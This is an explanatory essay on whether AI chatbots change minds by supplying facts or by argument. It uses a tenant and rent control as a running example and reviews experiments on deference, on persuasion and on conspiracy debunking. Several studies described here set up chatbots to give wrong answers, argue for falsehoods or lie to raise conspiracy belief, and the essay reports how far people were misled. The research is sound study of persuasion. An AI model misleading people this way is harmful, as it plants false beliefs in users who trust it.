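# Whether AI Persuades People by Argument or by Supplying Facts

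## Telling someone a fact and giving them an argument

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, favour or do. Most current research on it concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which learn from very large collections of text and reply to users in ordinary prose. These programs can supply information, and they can also argue for a conclusion. Psychologists and political scientists run experiments to find out how much conversations with them change opinions. Philosophers have studied informing and arguing for much longer. They ask when a hearer has good grounds to believe what someone tells them, and whether arguments change minds at all.

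People seem to respond differently to being told a fact and being given an argument. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot what a one-bedroom flat costs in her city, and it replies that the median rent is $1,900 a month. She will probably accept the figure and may use it to haggle with a landlord. If she then asks whether the city should cap rents, and the chatbot makes a competent case for rent control, she may read it to the end, find nothing wrong with it, and still oppose rent control.

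Survey evidence shows that people do go to these systems for information. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About four in ten said they used chatbots to search for information, and six in ten said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. (Reading a summary is not the same as believing it, of course.)

There is less evidence that AI arguments fail to persuade, and it conflicts. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), 266 people each discussed a controversial topic with an opinionated language model, and their opinions barely changed. The chatbot's stated position moved towards theirs instead. Anecdotes are mixed too. TechRadar's *I asked ChatGPT to change my mind about something I strongly believed* reports that it almost succeeded. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026),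 thousands of Americans discussed policy proposals with chatbots, and 44% of those who discussed US political questions said afterwards that the conversation had changed their views. So it is wrong to say that conversations with AI never change people's minds, but these answers don't show whether a new fact or a good piece of reasoning was responsible.

### What the hearer relies on

In philosophy, *testimony* occurs whenever one person tells something to another, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*. A belief rests on testimony when the hearer's reason for it is that the speaker said so. The tenant who believes the $1,900 figure because the chatbot gave it is relying on testimony. She has not seen the leases or the listings, and as Rebus Community's *Social Epistemology* points out, telling someone something does not pass on the evidence for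 it.

An *argument* offers reasons for a conclusion, and the hearer is supposed to weigh them for herself. In *The role of trust in argumentation*, Dutilh Novaes describes the usual contrast between argument and testimony, then questions it. On the usual view, someone who receives pure testimony trusts the sender's authority and asks for no further reasons, while someone who receives an argument engages with its content. When people speak of an AI's "reasoning" in this context, they mean the reasons in its reply, whatever computation produced them.

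One might object that accepting testimony is itself a small argument. On a view that goes back to David Hume, the hearer infers that a statement is probably true because speakers like this one have usually been right about such things. The tenant may reason this way, but then her premises are about the chatbot's record, not about rents, and they would support believing it about a train time just as well. Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary, thought that no inference was needed, since children trust people before they have any record to go on. On both accounts the belief depends on the speaker, and Richard Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* makes this central by distinguishing believing the speaker from believing the statement.

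That suggests a rough test: would the tenant still have a reason for her belief if she discovered that this chatbot makes things up? If not, she is relying on testimony. Otherwise, she is relying on an argument or on something she already knew. What she relies on can change over time. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who hears from Mary that Joan is in Arkansas and then receives a postcard from Joan. The belief then depends much less on Mary. Similarly, a tenant who has looked through fifty listings no longer depends much on the chatbot.

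*Deference* is adopting a belief or judgment because of who or what gave it, without weighing the reasons. Taking the rent figure on trust is a mild, everyday case. But the tenant can also defer when she has been given reasons, as when she skims five paragraphs in favour of rent control and adopts the conclusion because the chatbot seems well informed. Some philosophers hold that an expert's word should *replace* a hearer's other reasons. Critics quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reply that this would justify someone in believing an otherwise reliable pastor who declares women inferior to men. This dispute is about when people ought to defer, and doesn't settle the empirical question of how often they do.

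Here, the tenant's *beliefs* are about how things are, such as what the median rent is or whether caps discourage building. Her *attitude* is how much she favours or opposes rent control. One can change without the other. For example, she might learn that rents are higher than she thought and still oppose rent control.

*Persuasion* is changing beliefs or attitudes by communication rather than force. Experimenters usually count any such change, however it came about. Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas (2024) define a narrower kind, *rational* persuasion, in which one party intentionally gets another to adopt an attitude solely by providing reasons, and the other adopts it because she recognises some of those reasons. Her recognition of the reasons is the hardest of these conditions to observe.

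### Four hard cases

A mathematical proof is about as close as one can get to pure argument, because it need not contain any new facts. Suppose the chatbot points out that if the city holds rent rises to 3% a year while wages grow by 4%, rent must take a shrinking share of a tenant's wages. Each year multiplies the share by 1.03/1.04, or about 0.99, so a tenant who spends 40% of her wages on rent today would spend about 36% in ten years. She can check this on a calculator, and it holds however unreliable the chatbot is. Yet Dutilh Novaes, in *Can arguments change minds?*, recalls Wittgenstein's point that a correct proof may fail to persuade. And if a proof is too long for the reader to follow, she is relying on testimony, because she believes the result on the word of whoever checked it.

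A statistic inside an argument is harder to classify. Suppose the chatbot says the city should cap rents because evictions fell by a fifth after a neighbouring city did so. This has the form of an argument, and the tenant can judge for herself whether fewer evictions would be a good reason for a cap. But she has only the chatbot's word that evictions fell, so that premise is testimony.

Explanations mix fact and argument in a different way. If the chatbot explains that rents rose because the university admitted more students than the city had flats for, it takes the rise for granted and offers a cause. The student numbers are testimony, but the tenant can think through the step from scarcity to higher prices. Researchers also use the word "explanation" more loosely. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes earlier work in which misleading AI explanations persuaded people more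 than accurate ones did. Those misleading explanations gave reasons for calling a true claim false or a false claim true, so they are arguments in the sense used here.

A bare recommendation, such as "vote for the cap", contains no reason and no fact to check. If the tenant follows it, she defers to the judgment of whoever made it. The recommendation could count as testimony that the cap is the better policy, but it is doubtful that testimony supports such judgments as well as it supports factual claims. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a friend's word clearly justifies believing that a taco truck is open, but it is much less clear whether it also justifies believing that eating the truck's meat is wrong.

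### Most arguments are partly testimony

Here is an invented but fairly typical case for rent control, of the sort a chatbot might write.

1. Rents in this city have risen by 40% in five years.
2. Incomes have risen by 12%.
3. So rent takes a quarter more of a typical income than it did.
4. After a neighbouring city capped rents, evictions fell by a fifth.
5. Nobody should have to leave their neighbourhood because of the rent.
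6. So the city should cap rents.

Lines 1, 2 and 4 are *factual claims*, statements, true or false, that someone could check against evidence. The tenant has not checked them, so for her they are testimony. Line 3 is a calculation she can do herself (1.40 divided by 1.12 is 1.25). Line 5 is a value judgment, which she may share or reject. She has to weigh the last step. If she stops trusting the chatbot, lines 1, 2 and 4 lose their support, and so does the conclusion.

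Arguments between people also mix reasoning with facts taken on trust. Dutilh Novaes recounts how Derek Black, who grew up as the heir apparent of American white nationalism, gave it up after years of conversation with fellow students. Black would cite 12 studies on race and IQ, and the students would answer with 150 newer and better ones and explain how the statistics worked. Black later described this, correctly, as losing one argument after another. Black could follow the reasoning behind the statistics, but can hardly have rerun 150 studies. Most of what the students offered beyond that reasoning was findings that Black took on trust, from people Black had come to respect.

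The largest experiments on AI show the same mixture. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* reports that in a British study of almost 77,000 people, 19 AI models and over 700 political issues, the most persuasive arguments were those packed with facts and evidence. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, quotes the researchers' description of this strategy as "information-based argumentation", so the facts served as premises in arguments rather than replacing them.

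An argument can also persuade when its premises are false. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that models allowed to lie could raise people's belief in a conspiracy theory as well as lower it. We would expect this result if readers take much of the evidence on trust.

The question is therefore often how much of a message is fact and how much is argument. Counting lines gives only a rough answer, because the whole disagreement can be about a single line. A landlord might accept lines 1 to 4 and reject line 5. An argument may also persuade without supplying any new facts, by showing readers the significance of facts they already knew.

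### How experiments measure a change of mind

In the standard experiment, people first rate their agreement with a statement, often from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person to a treatment group, which talks with the AI about the issue, or a control group, which talks with it about something unrelated. Everyone rates the statement again after the conversation, and some researchers ask a third time weeks later.

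Suppose 200 tenants rate the statement "this city should cap rents", and the average ratings come out like this:

| Conversation | Before | After | A month later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent control (100 people) | 42 | 51 | 48 |
| Travel (100 people) | 42 | 44 | 44 |

The rent control group rose by 9 points, but the argument doesn't account for all of that, because the travel group rose by 2 points without hearing any argument, perhaps because being asked the question made people think about it. The *persuasive effect* is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, 51 minus 44, or 7 points. A month later it is 4 points, so a little over half has lasted. Random assignment allows this comparison because it leaves only chance differences between the groups at the start.

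Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans, used 65 policy proposals and six popular models, and assigned a quarter of the participants to a control chat about travel. The control was more important than usual because half of the 12 topics were about chatbots, and simply using one might change a person's views about them. The conversations lasted ten minutes on average. Afterward, participants' ratings had changed by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale for the US political questions and 1.30 points for the questions about AI.

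Even multiplied by ten, those figures are not comparable with the 7 points above. They average the size of each person's change, so movements in opposite directions do not cancel out, and they include the variation that appears whenever people answer the same question twice. The comparison with the control group is the better evidence, and it showed that discussing the issue shifted views. The researchers had not told the models to persuade anyone, and they describe the shifts as modest compared with those in studies that did.

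Averages also hide how much each person moved. A 7-point effect could mean that everyone moved 7 points, or that ten people in a hundred moved 70 and the rest didn't move. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* distinguishes a belief *switch*, where someone changes sides, from a belief *shift*, where they move towards or away from the AI's position. If 50 is the midpoint, a tenant who goes from 20 to 40 has shifted a long way but still opposes the cap, so she might well say that the chatbot didn't change her mind.

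### What a rating cannot show

Two tenants both raise their ratings from 42 to 55, but only one does so by weighing the reasons. That tenant works through the calculation about incomes and decides that it matters. The other defers to the chatbot because she assumes it knows more about housing than she does.

Asking people what persuaded them may not settle the question. Dutilh Novaes notes that when an argument seems to have changed someone's mind, the real cause may be money or a wish to belong to a group, and that people often can't tell what moved them. This makes reports of being persuaded less reliable and, presumably, reports of never being persuaded too.

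Conversation transcripts give some further evidence. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which an AI tried to change people's minds while presenting itself either as a person or as an AI. People who thought they were talking to an AI disagreed less openly, wrote "but" and "however" less often, and gave fewer reasons for their own side. Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with something they cannot persuade, so they don't talk themselves further into their original view. These differences would not show up in a final rating. But the transcript looks much the same whether someone who has stopped arguing back is listening carefully or just going along.

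The puzzle about the tenant combines three claims, and any of them could be false while the others are true:

1. People readily accept facts from an AI.
2. An AI's reasoning moves them less than its facts do.
3. The difference comes from the kind of content, and not only from the topic.

Topic may also affect how people respond. The median rent can be checked, and few people have much stake in the answer, while rent control divides people by interests and values. Dutilh Novaes reports that group discussion reliably improves answers to problems with one right solution, as in mathematics or logic, but that there is no conclusive evidence that it does the same for questions of value. So the tenant might readily accept the chatbot's reasoning about rent and wages but resist an unwelcome fact about rent control. A fair test would stay on one topic, giving one group only the eviction figure and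 another only reasoning from facts they already had, and then compare how much each group's views on the cap changed.

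## How readily people learn and accept facts from a language model

The claim that people readily accept facts from an AI seems the safest of the three in the tenant's puzzle, but it is hard to test because trusting and careful readers end up with the same beliefs whenever the AI is right. To tell them apart, researchers have to make the AI wrong some of the time and see who accepts the errors. Testing whether people learn anything at all is easier, since researchers can compare a chatbot with another source, such as a search engine.

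### What people learn from a summary

*Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025) describes a prototype voting-advice chatbot that answers political questions briefly and plainly. Its users mostly thought they had learned something. They gave a median rating of 5 out of 7 when asked whether they had "gained more understanding of the political landscape", and the middle half of the ratings ran from 4 to 6. The odds of reporting a higher gain were about two and a half times as high for users who felt somewhat unsure of their grasp of politics as for the most self-assured users.

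People who liked AI or already used chatbots a lot reported learning more, which makes the ratings harder to interpret. They may have known how to get more out of the program, or they may have rated it highly because they think well of chatbots in general. The ratings also can't show whether the same people would have learned as much from a search engine.

*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 people, some online and some in a laboratory. Participants learned about a topic from either a language model's synthesis or an ordinary web search. Those who read the synthesis tended to gain shallower knowledge, even when the core facts in the two sets of results were the same. Melumad and Yun's explanation is that people searching the web have to find the sources, decide what matters and fit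 the pieces together themselves, whereas the language model does this for people who read its summary.

People who had worked harder felt that they knew more, and other people noticed the difference too. infoDOCKET (2025) reports that 1,501 evaluators, who did not know where the advice came from, read advice that participants had written after their research. They found the advice based on language models less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

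So a summary may give the tenant the $1,900 median just as well as a morning of searching would. But if she reads fifty listings, she may also notice that flats near the station cost more and that the cheap ones have no heating, and she can use that when she haggles. Melumad and Yun similarly think language models are less useful when the goal is to learn how to do something.

The setting may exaggerate the effect. PsyPost points out that the participants' pay did not depend on how good their advice was. Someone about to sign a lease has more reason to read a summary closely and ask follow-up questions. Although the people who read the summaries learned shallowly, nothing in these experiments suggests that they doubted what they read.

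### Following an answer that is wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested belief more directly by making a chatbot give wrong answers. They were looking for what they call "cognitive surrender", a form of deference in which people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of working one out.

Their questions came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the answer that comes to mind first is tempting but wrong. In an invented puzzle of the same kind, a flat and a parking space together cost $1,100 a month, and the flat costs $1,000 more than the space. How much does the space cost? The tempting answer is $100, but then the flat would cost $1,000, only $900 more. The correct answer is $50.

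In the first experiment, 359 people each tried seven puzzles in a laboratory. 121 worked alone, and the other 238 could use a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random, with a short explanation each time. Those with the chat window opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of the correct answers and 80% of the wrong ones.

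The 80% figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence. Many people would have reached the same wrong answer by themselves, so some of those who "followed" the chatbot had already made the mistake. Accuracy is a better measure of its influence. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. With the chatbot available, they solved 71.0% when it was set to give right answers and 31.5% when it was set to give wrong ones. The wrong answers therefore lowered accuracy by about 14 points, averaged over all the puzzles, including those where people never opened the chat. If the chatbot made no difference on those puzzles, it lowered accuracy on the rest by about 27 points.

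People with the chatbot also rated their overall confidence higher, at 77% compared with 65% for those working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Getting more wrong answers did not significantly lower their confidence.

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment (485 people), some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. In their third (450 people), some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. The gap between how often people followed the chatbot's right answers and how often they followed its wrong ones roughly measures how well they could tell the two apart.

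| Condition | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, chatbot available | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 |
| Experiment 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 |
| Experiment 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 |
| Experiment 3, no reward or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 |
| Experiment 3, reward and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 |

Without rewards and feedback, people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The negative gap under time pressure is not good evidence that haste makes people prefer wrong answers, since the difference between the two halves of that experiment was not statistically significant. With both rewards and feedback, people did much better and rejected wrong answers more than twice as often. Because the same people got both, the experiment cannot separate their effects.

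Even so, wrong answers from the chatbot reduced accuracy no less among people who had rewards and feedback. They were right 64.2% of the time on puzzles without the chatbot and 45.5% of the time when the chatbot was wrong, a loss of about 19 points. Accuracy among the other participants fell from 42.4% to 30.7%, a loss of about 12 points. The difference between those losses could easily be due to chance.

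These experiments also provide evidence on whether people resist AI's *reasoning*. The puzzles, like the calculation about rents and wages, contained everything a reader needed to check the chatbot's answer and explanation. Many people accepted a bad explanation, or skipped the explanation and just used the number. We would expect more resistance if people generally accepted facts from an AI but balked at its reasoning. People have little reason to care about the price of an imaginary parking space, though, so the finding may not carry over to rent control.

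### Steering people towards right and wrong answers

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the chatbot gave answers only when people consulted it. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI that actively argued for an answer with human persuaders who had money at stake.

The main experiment had 888 quiz takers and 354 human persuaders. Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers, including trivia and forecasts of future events, and quiz takers earned money for correct answers. A group of 180 took the quiz alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader during each question, and 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in 2024. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker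 chose the answer they had argued for. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and that its input "may or may not be helpful", and they were not allowed to search the web.

The table gives the percentage of questions that quiz takers answered correctly.

| Persuader | Arguing for the right answer | Arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (quiz taken alone) | 70.2% | 70.2% |
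| Human with money at stake | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude raised people's accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for a falsehood. Human persuaders moved accuracy by 7.8 points in each direction. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 replaced the forecasts with questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories. Accuracy was 75.3% among people working alone, 83.6% when the model argued for the right answer, and 57.8% when it argued for the wrong one.

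People working alone got 70% of answers right. Claude corrected about two fifths of their errors when it argued for the truth, and led them to get wrong about a fifth of the answers they would otherwise have got right when it argued for falsehoods. By this measure, people accepted the truth about twice as readily as falsehood. Falsehood still had a slightly larger overall effect, because there were more right answers to change than errors to correct.

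Quiz takers may have resisted false arguments because they already knew the answers, rather than because they could sense which arguments were sound. Suppose, as a simplification, that they either knew an answer or guessed at random between two options. To score 70%, they would have to know about 40% of the answers and guess the other 60%, getting half of those right. If Claude influenced only the guesses, it corrected 41% of the wrong ones and spoiled 51% of the right ones. On this model, the apparent preference for truth disappears, because people who didn't know the answer were about as easy to mislead as to inform. The model ignores the hunches and partial memories that real quiz takers have.

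Arguing about a question with a checkable answer falls between teaching and persuading. When Claude argues for the right answer, it does roughly what a tutor does. The quiz taker wants to know the answer, is paid for knowing it, and faces no social penalty for changing her mind. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a penalty may have made people easier to persuade. But a tutor does not normally pick an answer at random and argue for it whether or not it is true. The quiz taker faces an advocate, as she would in a debate about rent control, and the honest and dishonest messages look much alike to her.

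The quiz also measured beliefs, through the answers people chose, whereas most persuasion experiments measure attitudes. The design does not separate testimony from argument, since a message that names an answer and gives reasons for it could work as either. A group whose AI named an answer without giving reasons would have helped to separate them. Liu and colleagues did not test anyone again later, so the 12-point gain may not have been lasting knowledge.

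The study looked for features of the messages that might explain Claude's advantage. Claude's messages for each question averaged 70 words, against 14 for the humans, but length did not reliably predict success once the researchers took other features into account. Using words such as "absolutely" and "completely" did predict success. Claude used more of these words, which statistically accounted for about 1.4 points of its roughly 8-point lead in how often people chose the answer it argued for. The words may, however, be a proxy for something else about how the model writes.

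### People who check or refuse

In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants opened the chat at most once. Whether the chatbot was set to be right or wrong made no significant difference to how many puzzles they solved, as one would expect if they were ignoring it. They trusted AI less than the other participants did and enjoyed effortful thinking more, but they did no better on a short intelligence test.

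Across all three experiments, when people opened the chat and got a wrong answer, they adopted it 73% of the time. They overruled it and found the correct answer 20% of the time, and overruled it but were still wrong 7% of the time. With rewards and feedback, the share of wrong answers that people overruled and corrected rose to 37%.

Quiz takers in Liu and colleagues' experiments became warier of Claude as the quiz went on. On the first question, they chose Claude's answer about 13 points more often than a human persuader's, but this lead shrank by about a point with each further question. The decline came mostly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer, where agreement fell by 1.6 points per question, while agreement did not fall significantly when it argued for the right one. Agreement with human persuaders did not decline in either case.

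People seem to have agreed with an AI less often after catching it arguing for a wrong answer. Liu and colleagues picked out quiz takers who stayed at least 80% confident in the correct answer while Claude argued against it. After such an episode, people agreed with Claude 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. For DeepSeek, the figures were 57.4% and 67.0%. For human persuaders, they were 59.1% and 60.0%. If the people who caught the AI out were simply more knowledgeable or more stubborn, the same gap should have appeared with human persuaders. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that people hold an error against an AI more than against a person.

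These people could tell that the AI was wrong only because they already knew the answer. The rules barred them from looking anything up, and Shaw and Nave likewise told their online participants not to use outside help. Both sets of experiments therefore removed the most ordinary way of checking a chatbot, which is to consult another source. The tenant can open a listings site, but we cannot tell from these experiments how often people like her do so.

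### How often the models are wrong

Shaw and Nave's chatbot and Liu and colleagues' persuader were each wrong about half the time. People who followed real chatbots as readily as these participants did would often be misled if those chatbots were equally inaccurate, but would benefit if they were nearly always right.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures factual recall with 6,000 questions on subjects that include law, health, business and software engineering. The firm's *AA-Omniscience* defines "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and admissions of not knowing. A rate of 50% means that the model gave a wrong answer half the times it failed to give the correct one, not that half of all its answers were false.

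The rate of guessing varies widely between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put it at 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in late October 2026. Newer models don't always guess less. Carbon guessed more often than the earlier Argon, though it also answered 10 percentage points more of the questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in November.

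For someone deciding whether to believe a model's answer, it is more useful to know how often the model is right when it gives one. The published results imply that about 93% of Carbon's definite answers were right. It answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the rest, or about 5% of all the questions. The October results don't include the percentage Opus 5.5 got right, but they do include its overall score of 48, which is in effect the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Half of its failures were wrong answers, so it must have got about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong.

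| Model | Hallucination rate | Right, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions | Right, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48% | 2% | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58% | 5% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65% | 17% | 79% |

GPT-6.2 Astra got more of the questions right than any model except Claude Fable 5.2. Of the questions it didn't get right, it gave wrong answers to 59%. If it got more than 65% of all the questions right, it gave wrong answers to at most about a fifth of them.

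These figures probably overstate how often the tenant will get a wrong answer about rents, because the questions are meant to be harder than those most people ask chatbots, and a model that can search the web may do better than it would from memory alone. The figures also leave out the false claims that models make when someone has told them to persuade. Still, the risk depends a lot on which model she uses. If she asked questions this hard and believed every definite answer, she would pick up a false belief roughly one time in 14 from Carbon and one time in five from Opus 5.5.

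### How far acceptance tracks accuracy

People follow right answers more often than wrong ones. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the difference was usually small, between 6 and 13 points when participants had no deadline, reward or feedback. In the third experiment, where participants rated their confidence in each answer separately, they were about as confident when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right.

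This doesn't necessarily mean they were foolish. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy, and the participants had no way of knowing that this one was rigged. If they expected it to perform as chatbots do in ordinary use, where they are right much more than half the time, then following most of its answers was a reasonable bet. But they were not very good at telling whether a particular answer was wrong.

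People were better at accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones when they had something to compare the answers with. In the quiz, that was what they already knew. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, it may have been the feedback after each puzzle on whether they had got it right. In everyday use, people often have neither, because they tend to ask about things they don't know and may never find out that an answer was wrong. If the chatbot tells the tenant that the median rent is $1,700 when it is really $1,900, and her landlord lowers the rent by $50 to keep her, she will probably still think the figure was correct.

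## What happens when the AI must persuade without facts

If facts make an AI persuasive, it should change few minds without them. Researchers have tested this with *ablations*, experiments that remove one ingredient of a treatment to see whether the effect remains. Most of the effect disappeared both in conversations about conspiracy theories and in conversations about elections. But the instructions that kept the AI from using facts also kept it from using reasoning.

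### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The conspiracy experiments build on work that Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in 2024. The three researchers asked people to name a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why. A language model condensed each answer into one sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. They then discussed the theory with a chatbot whose hidden instructions were to talk them out of it, and rated the sentence again. The effects were large, at 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations in the two experiments, and lasted at least two months. Earlier attempts to correct conspiracy theories usually had modest effects, which were often smaller or absent among committed believers.

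There were several possible reasons for this. The chatbot may have had good evidence. But the researchers had also told participants that it was neutral, so people might have deferred to it as an impartial authority, or a patient conversation might have made them less defensive. The ratings also may not have measured only belief in the theory, because the sentence participants rated often included their own evidence. Someone could lower their rating by giving up one bad reason while still believing the theory.

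In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations in two experiments with 2,193 US adults, changing one feature at a time. The first had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4. Everyone started at 50 or above on the scale, with an average of about 82. The baseline version closely copied the 2024 conversations, with three rounds of chat.

| Version | What changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
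|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 10.9 |
| Just-the-Facts | The AI aimed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | The AI kept its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Overt | Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them | 9.1 |
| Adversarial | Participants thought of the chat as a debate | 11.9 |
| Abstracted Summary | The rated sentence left out the participant's evidence | 13.3 |
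| Belief-First Rating | Participants rated the theory before describing their evidence | 10.3 |
| No Facts | The AI could not use evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the No Facts version did clearly worse than the baseline. It also turned fewer believers into disbelievers. Of the people whose belief started above 50, 5.7% finished below 50, compared with 16.5% in the baseline.

The other versions look alike partly because the experiment was too small to tell them apart. It could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the baseline effect. Warning people that the AI would try to persuade them, for example, may reduce the effect by a couple of points. But those changes are unlikely to have halved the effect, whereas No Facts cut it by about two thirds.

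The second experiment had 903 participants, used the newer GPT-5.2, and included a control group that chatted about firefighters, American medical care, or cats and dogs. Belief fell by 1.4 points in the control group, by 14.6 points among people who had a full conversation about the theory, and by 11.8 points among people who read a single message addressing their reasons but couldn't reply. Relative to the control group, the single message had about 79% of the effect of the full conversation, though anything from 58% to 101% is plausible. So most of the effect probably doesn't depend on exchanging messages with the AI.

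The control group also helps to interpret the first experiment, which didn't have one. If belief in that experiment would have fallen by 1.4 points without any argument, the persuasive effect was about 9.5 points for the baseline and about 2.4 for No Facts, roughly a quarter as much. These estimates are rough because the two experiments used different models and slightly different procedures.

### What was left without facts

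The hidden instructions for No Facts barred "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking, alternative explanations, and/or reason-based persuasion strategies". The AI still had to make clear that it thought the theory was false.

Without facts, the AI told stories, drew analogies and appealed to feelings. In 91% of these conversations, its opening message encouraged empathy, for instance by asking the participant to think of the victims of 9/11. It told someone who believed that 5G had caused COVID-19 that ideas catch on like a new song, which you start noticing everywhere, and that person's belief fell from 75 to 20. Someone who was certain that Jeffrey Epstein had not killed himself read about our desire for justice and our fear of unchecked power, and stayed at 100. The AI wrote an average of 829 words in these conversations, compared with 588 in the Concise version, so a lack of words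 can't explain the weak effect.

The instructions didn't remove all reasoning, however. In one conversation about a secret group that supposedly controls society, the AI pointed out how hard it is for a few friends to keep a secret, then asked the participant to imagine a worldwide group keeping far bigger ones for centuries. This argument relies on common knowledge. The participant's belief fell from 75 to 50. One person's change proves little, but some of the 3.8-point drop may be due to arguments the AI made despite its instructions.

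The No Facts condition also tests whether participants were deferring to the AI. The AI still told them that the theory was false, so if they had mainly been deferring to it on that question, leaving out the evidence should have reduced the effect only slightly. The effect dropped a lot, which suggests that most people wanted more than the AI's word.

They could still have taken the evidence itself on trust, like the tenant with the eviction figure. Very few people would look up a chatbot's claim that the steel in the Twin Towers reached 1,000°C.

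Facts might also persuade people by making the AI seem knowledgeable. A chatbot sounds more like an expert when it discusses the steel than when it talks about catchy songs. If so, removing the facts would make the AI less persuasive even if nobody had weighed them as evidence. Costello and colleagues found that participants who trusted AI more were somewhat easier to persuade, but that the conversations also worked on those who trusted it little. The AI's apparent authority may therefore explain part of the effect, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

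### Were the facts or the reasoning responsible?

Costello and colleagues acknowledge that the No Facts instructions removed several things at once, including specific facts, citations and precision. Reasoned rebuttal disappeared along with the evidence, which is the main obstacle to telling whether facts or reasoning persuade people. The experiment shows that the combination matters, but it can't show whether facts without reasoning or reasoning without new facts would have persuaded people, or whether both were needed.

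Despite its name, the Just-the-Facts version still had the AI make arguments. Its instructions were to describe the key evidence, explain why particular claims were true or false, and say what this implied about the theory as a whole. The AI therefore persuaded people without needing to try, but not necessarily with bare facts alone.

The researchers also had one language model extract the factual claims from every message the AI wrote about the conspiracy theories, and another sort them into six types. *Specific empirical* claims are concrete and checkable, such as that the Apollo flag had a horizontal rod along its top edge. *Inferential* claims are about what would follow if the theory were true, such as that faking the moon landing would have required thousands of people to keep the secret for over 50 years.

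| Type of claim | First experiment, all versions | No Facts version only | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific empirical | 47.4% | 9.9% | 37.2% |
| Inferential | 4.1% | 1.3% | 16.4% |
| How to judge evidence | 2.9% | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| Moral or political | 6.2% | 22.4% | 1.7% |
| Background or definitions | 24.1% | 48.7% | 22.5% |
| Too general to check | 15.2% | 17.6% | 18.9% |

The first column doesn't show that the AI used little reasoning, because the extraction instructions asked only for specific factual claims and told the model to leave out opinions, advice and rhetoric. If the AI mentions the rod and then says that the flag therefore needed no wind to stand out, the inference may not count as a claim at all. The 4% is the share of extracted claims that were inferential, and reasoning could make up a much larger share of what the AI wrote.

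Baseline conversations averaged about 26 claims, including about 12.5 specific empirical claims and one inferential claim. No Facts conversations averaged about seven claims, including 0.7 specific empirical claims and 0.1 inferential claims. Both types fell by more than 90%, so the drop in persuasion could be due to losing either type.

Differences between individual conversations give some further evidence that reasoning helped persuade people. Across both experiments, when the inferential share of claims was 10 percentage points higher, belief fell by an extra 1.5 points on average. The same increase in the specific empirical share was associated with an extra fall of only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. Facts may still have helped. Most conversations outside No Facts contained plenty of them, so a few more may have added little.

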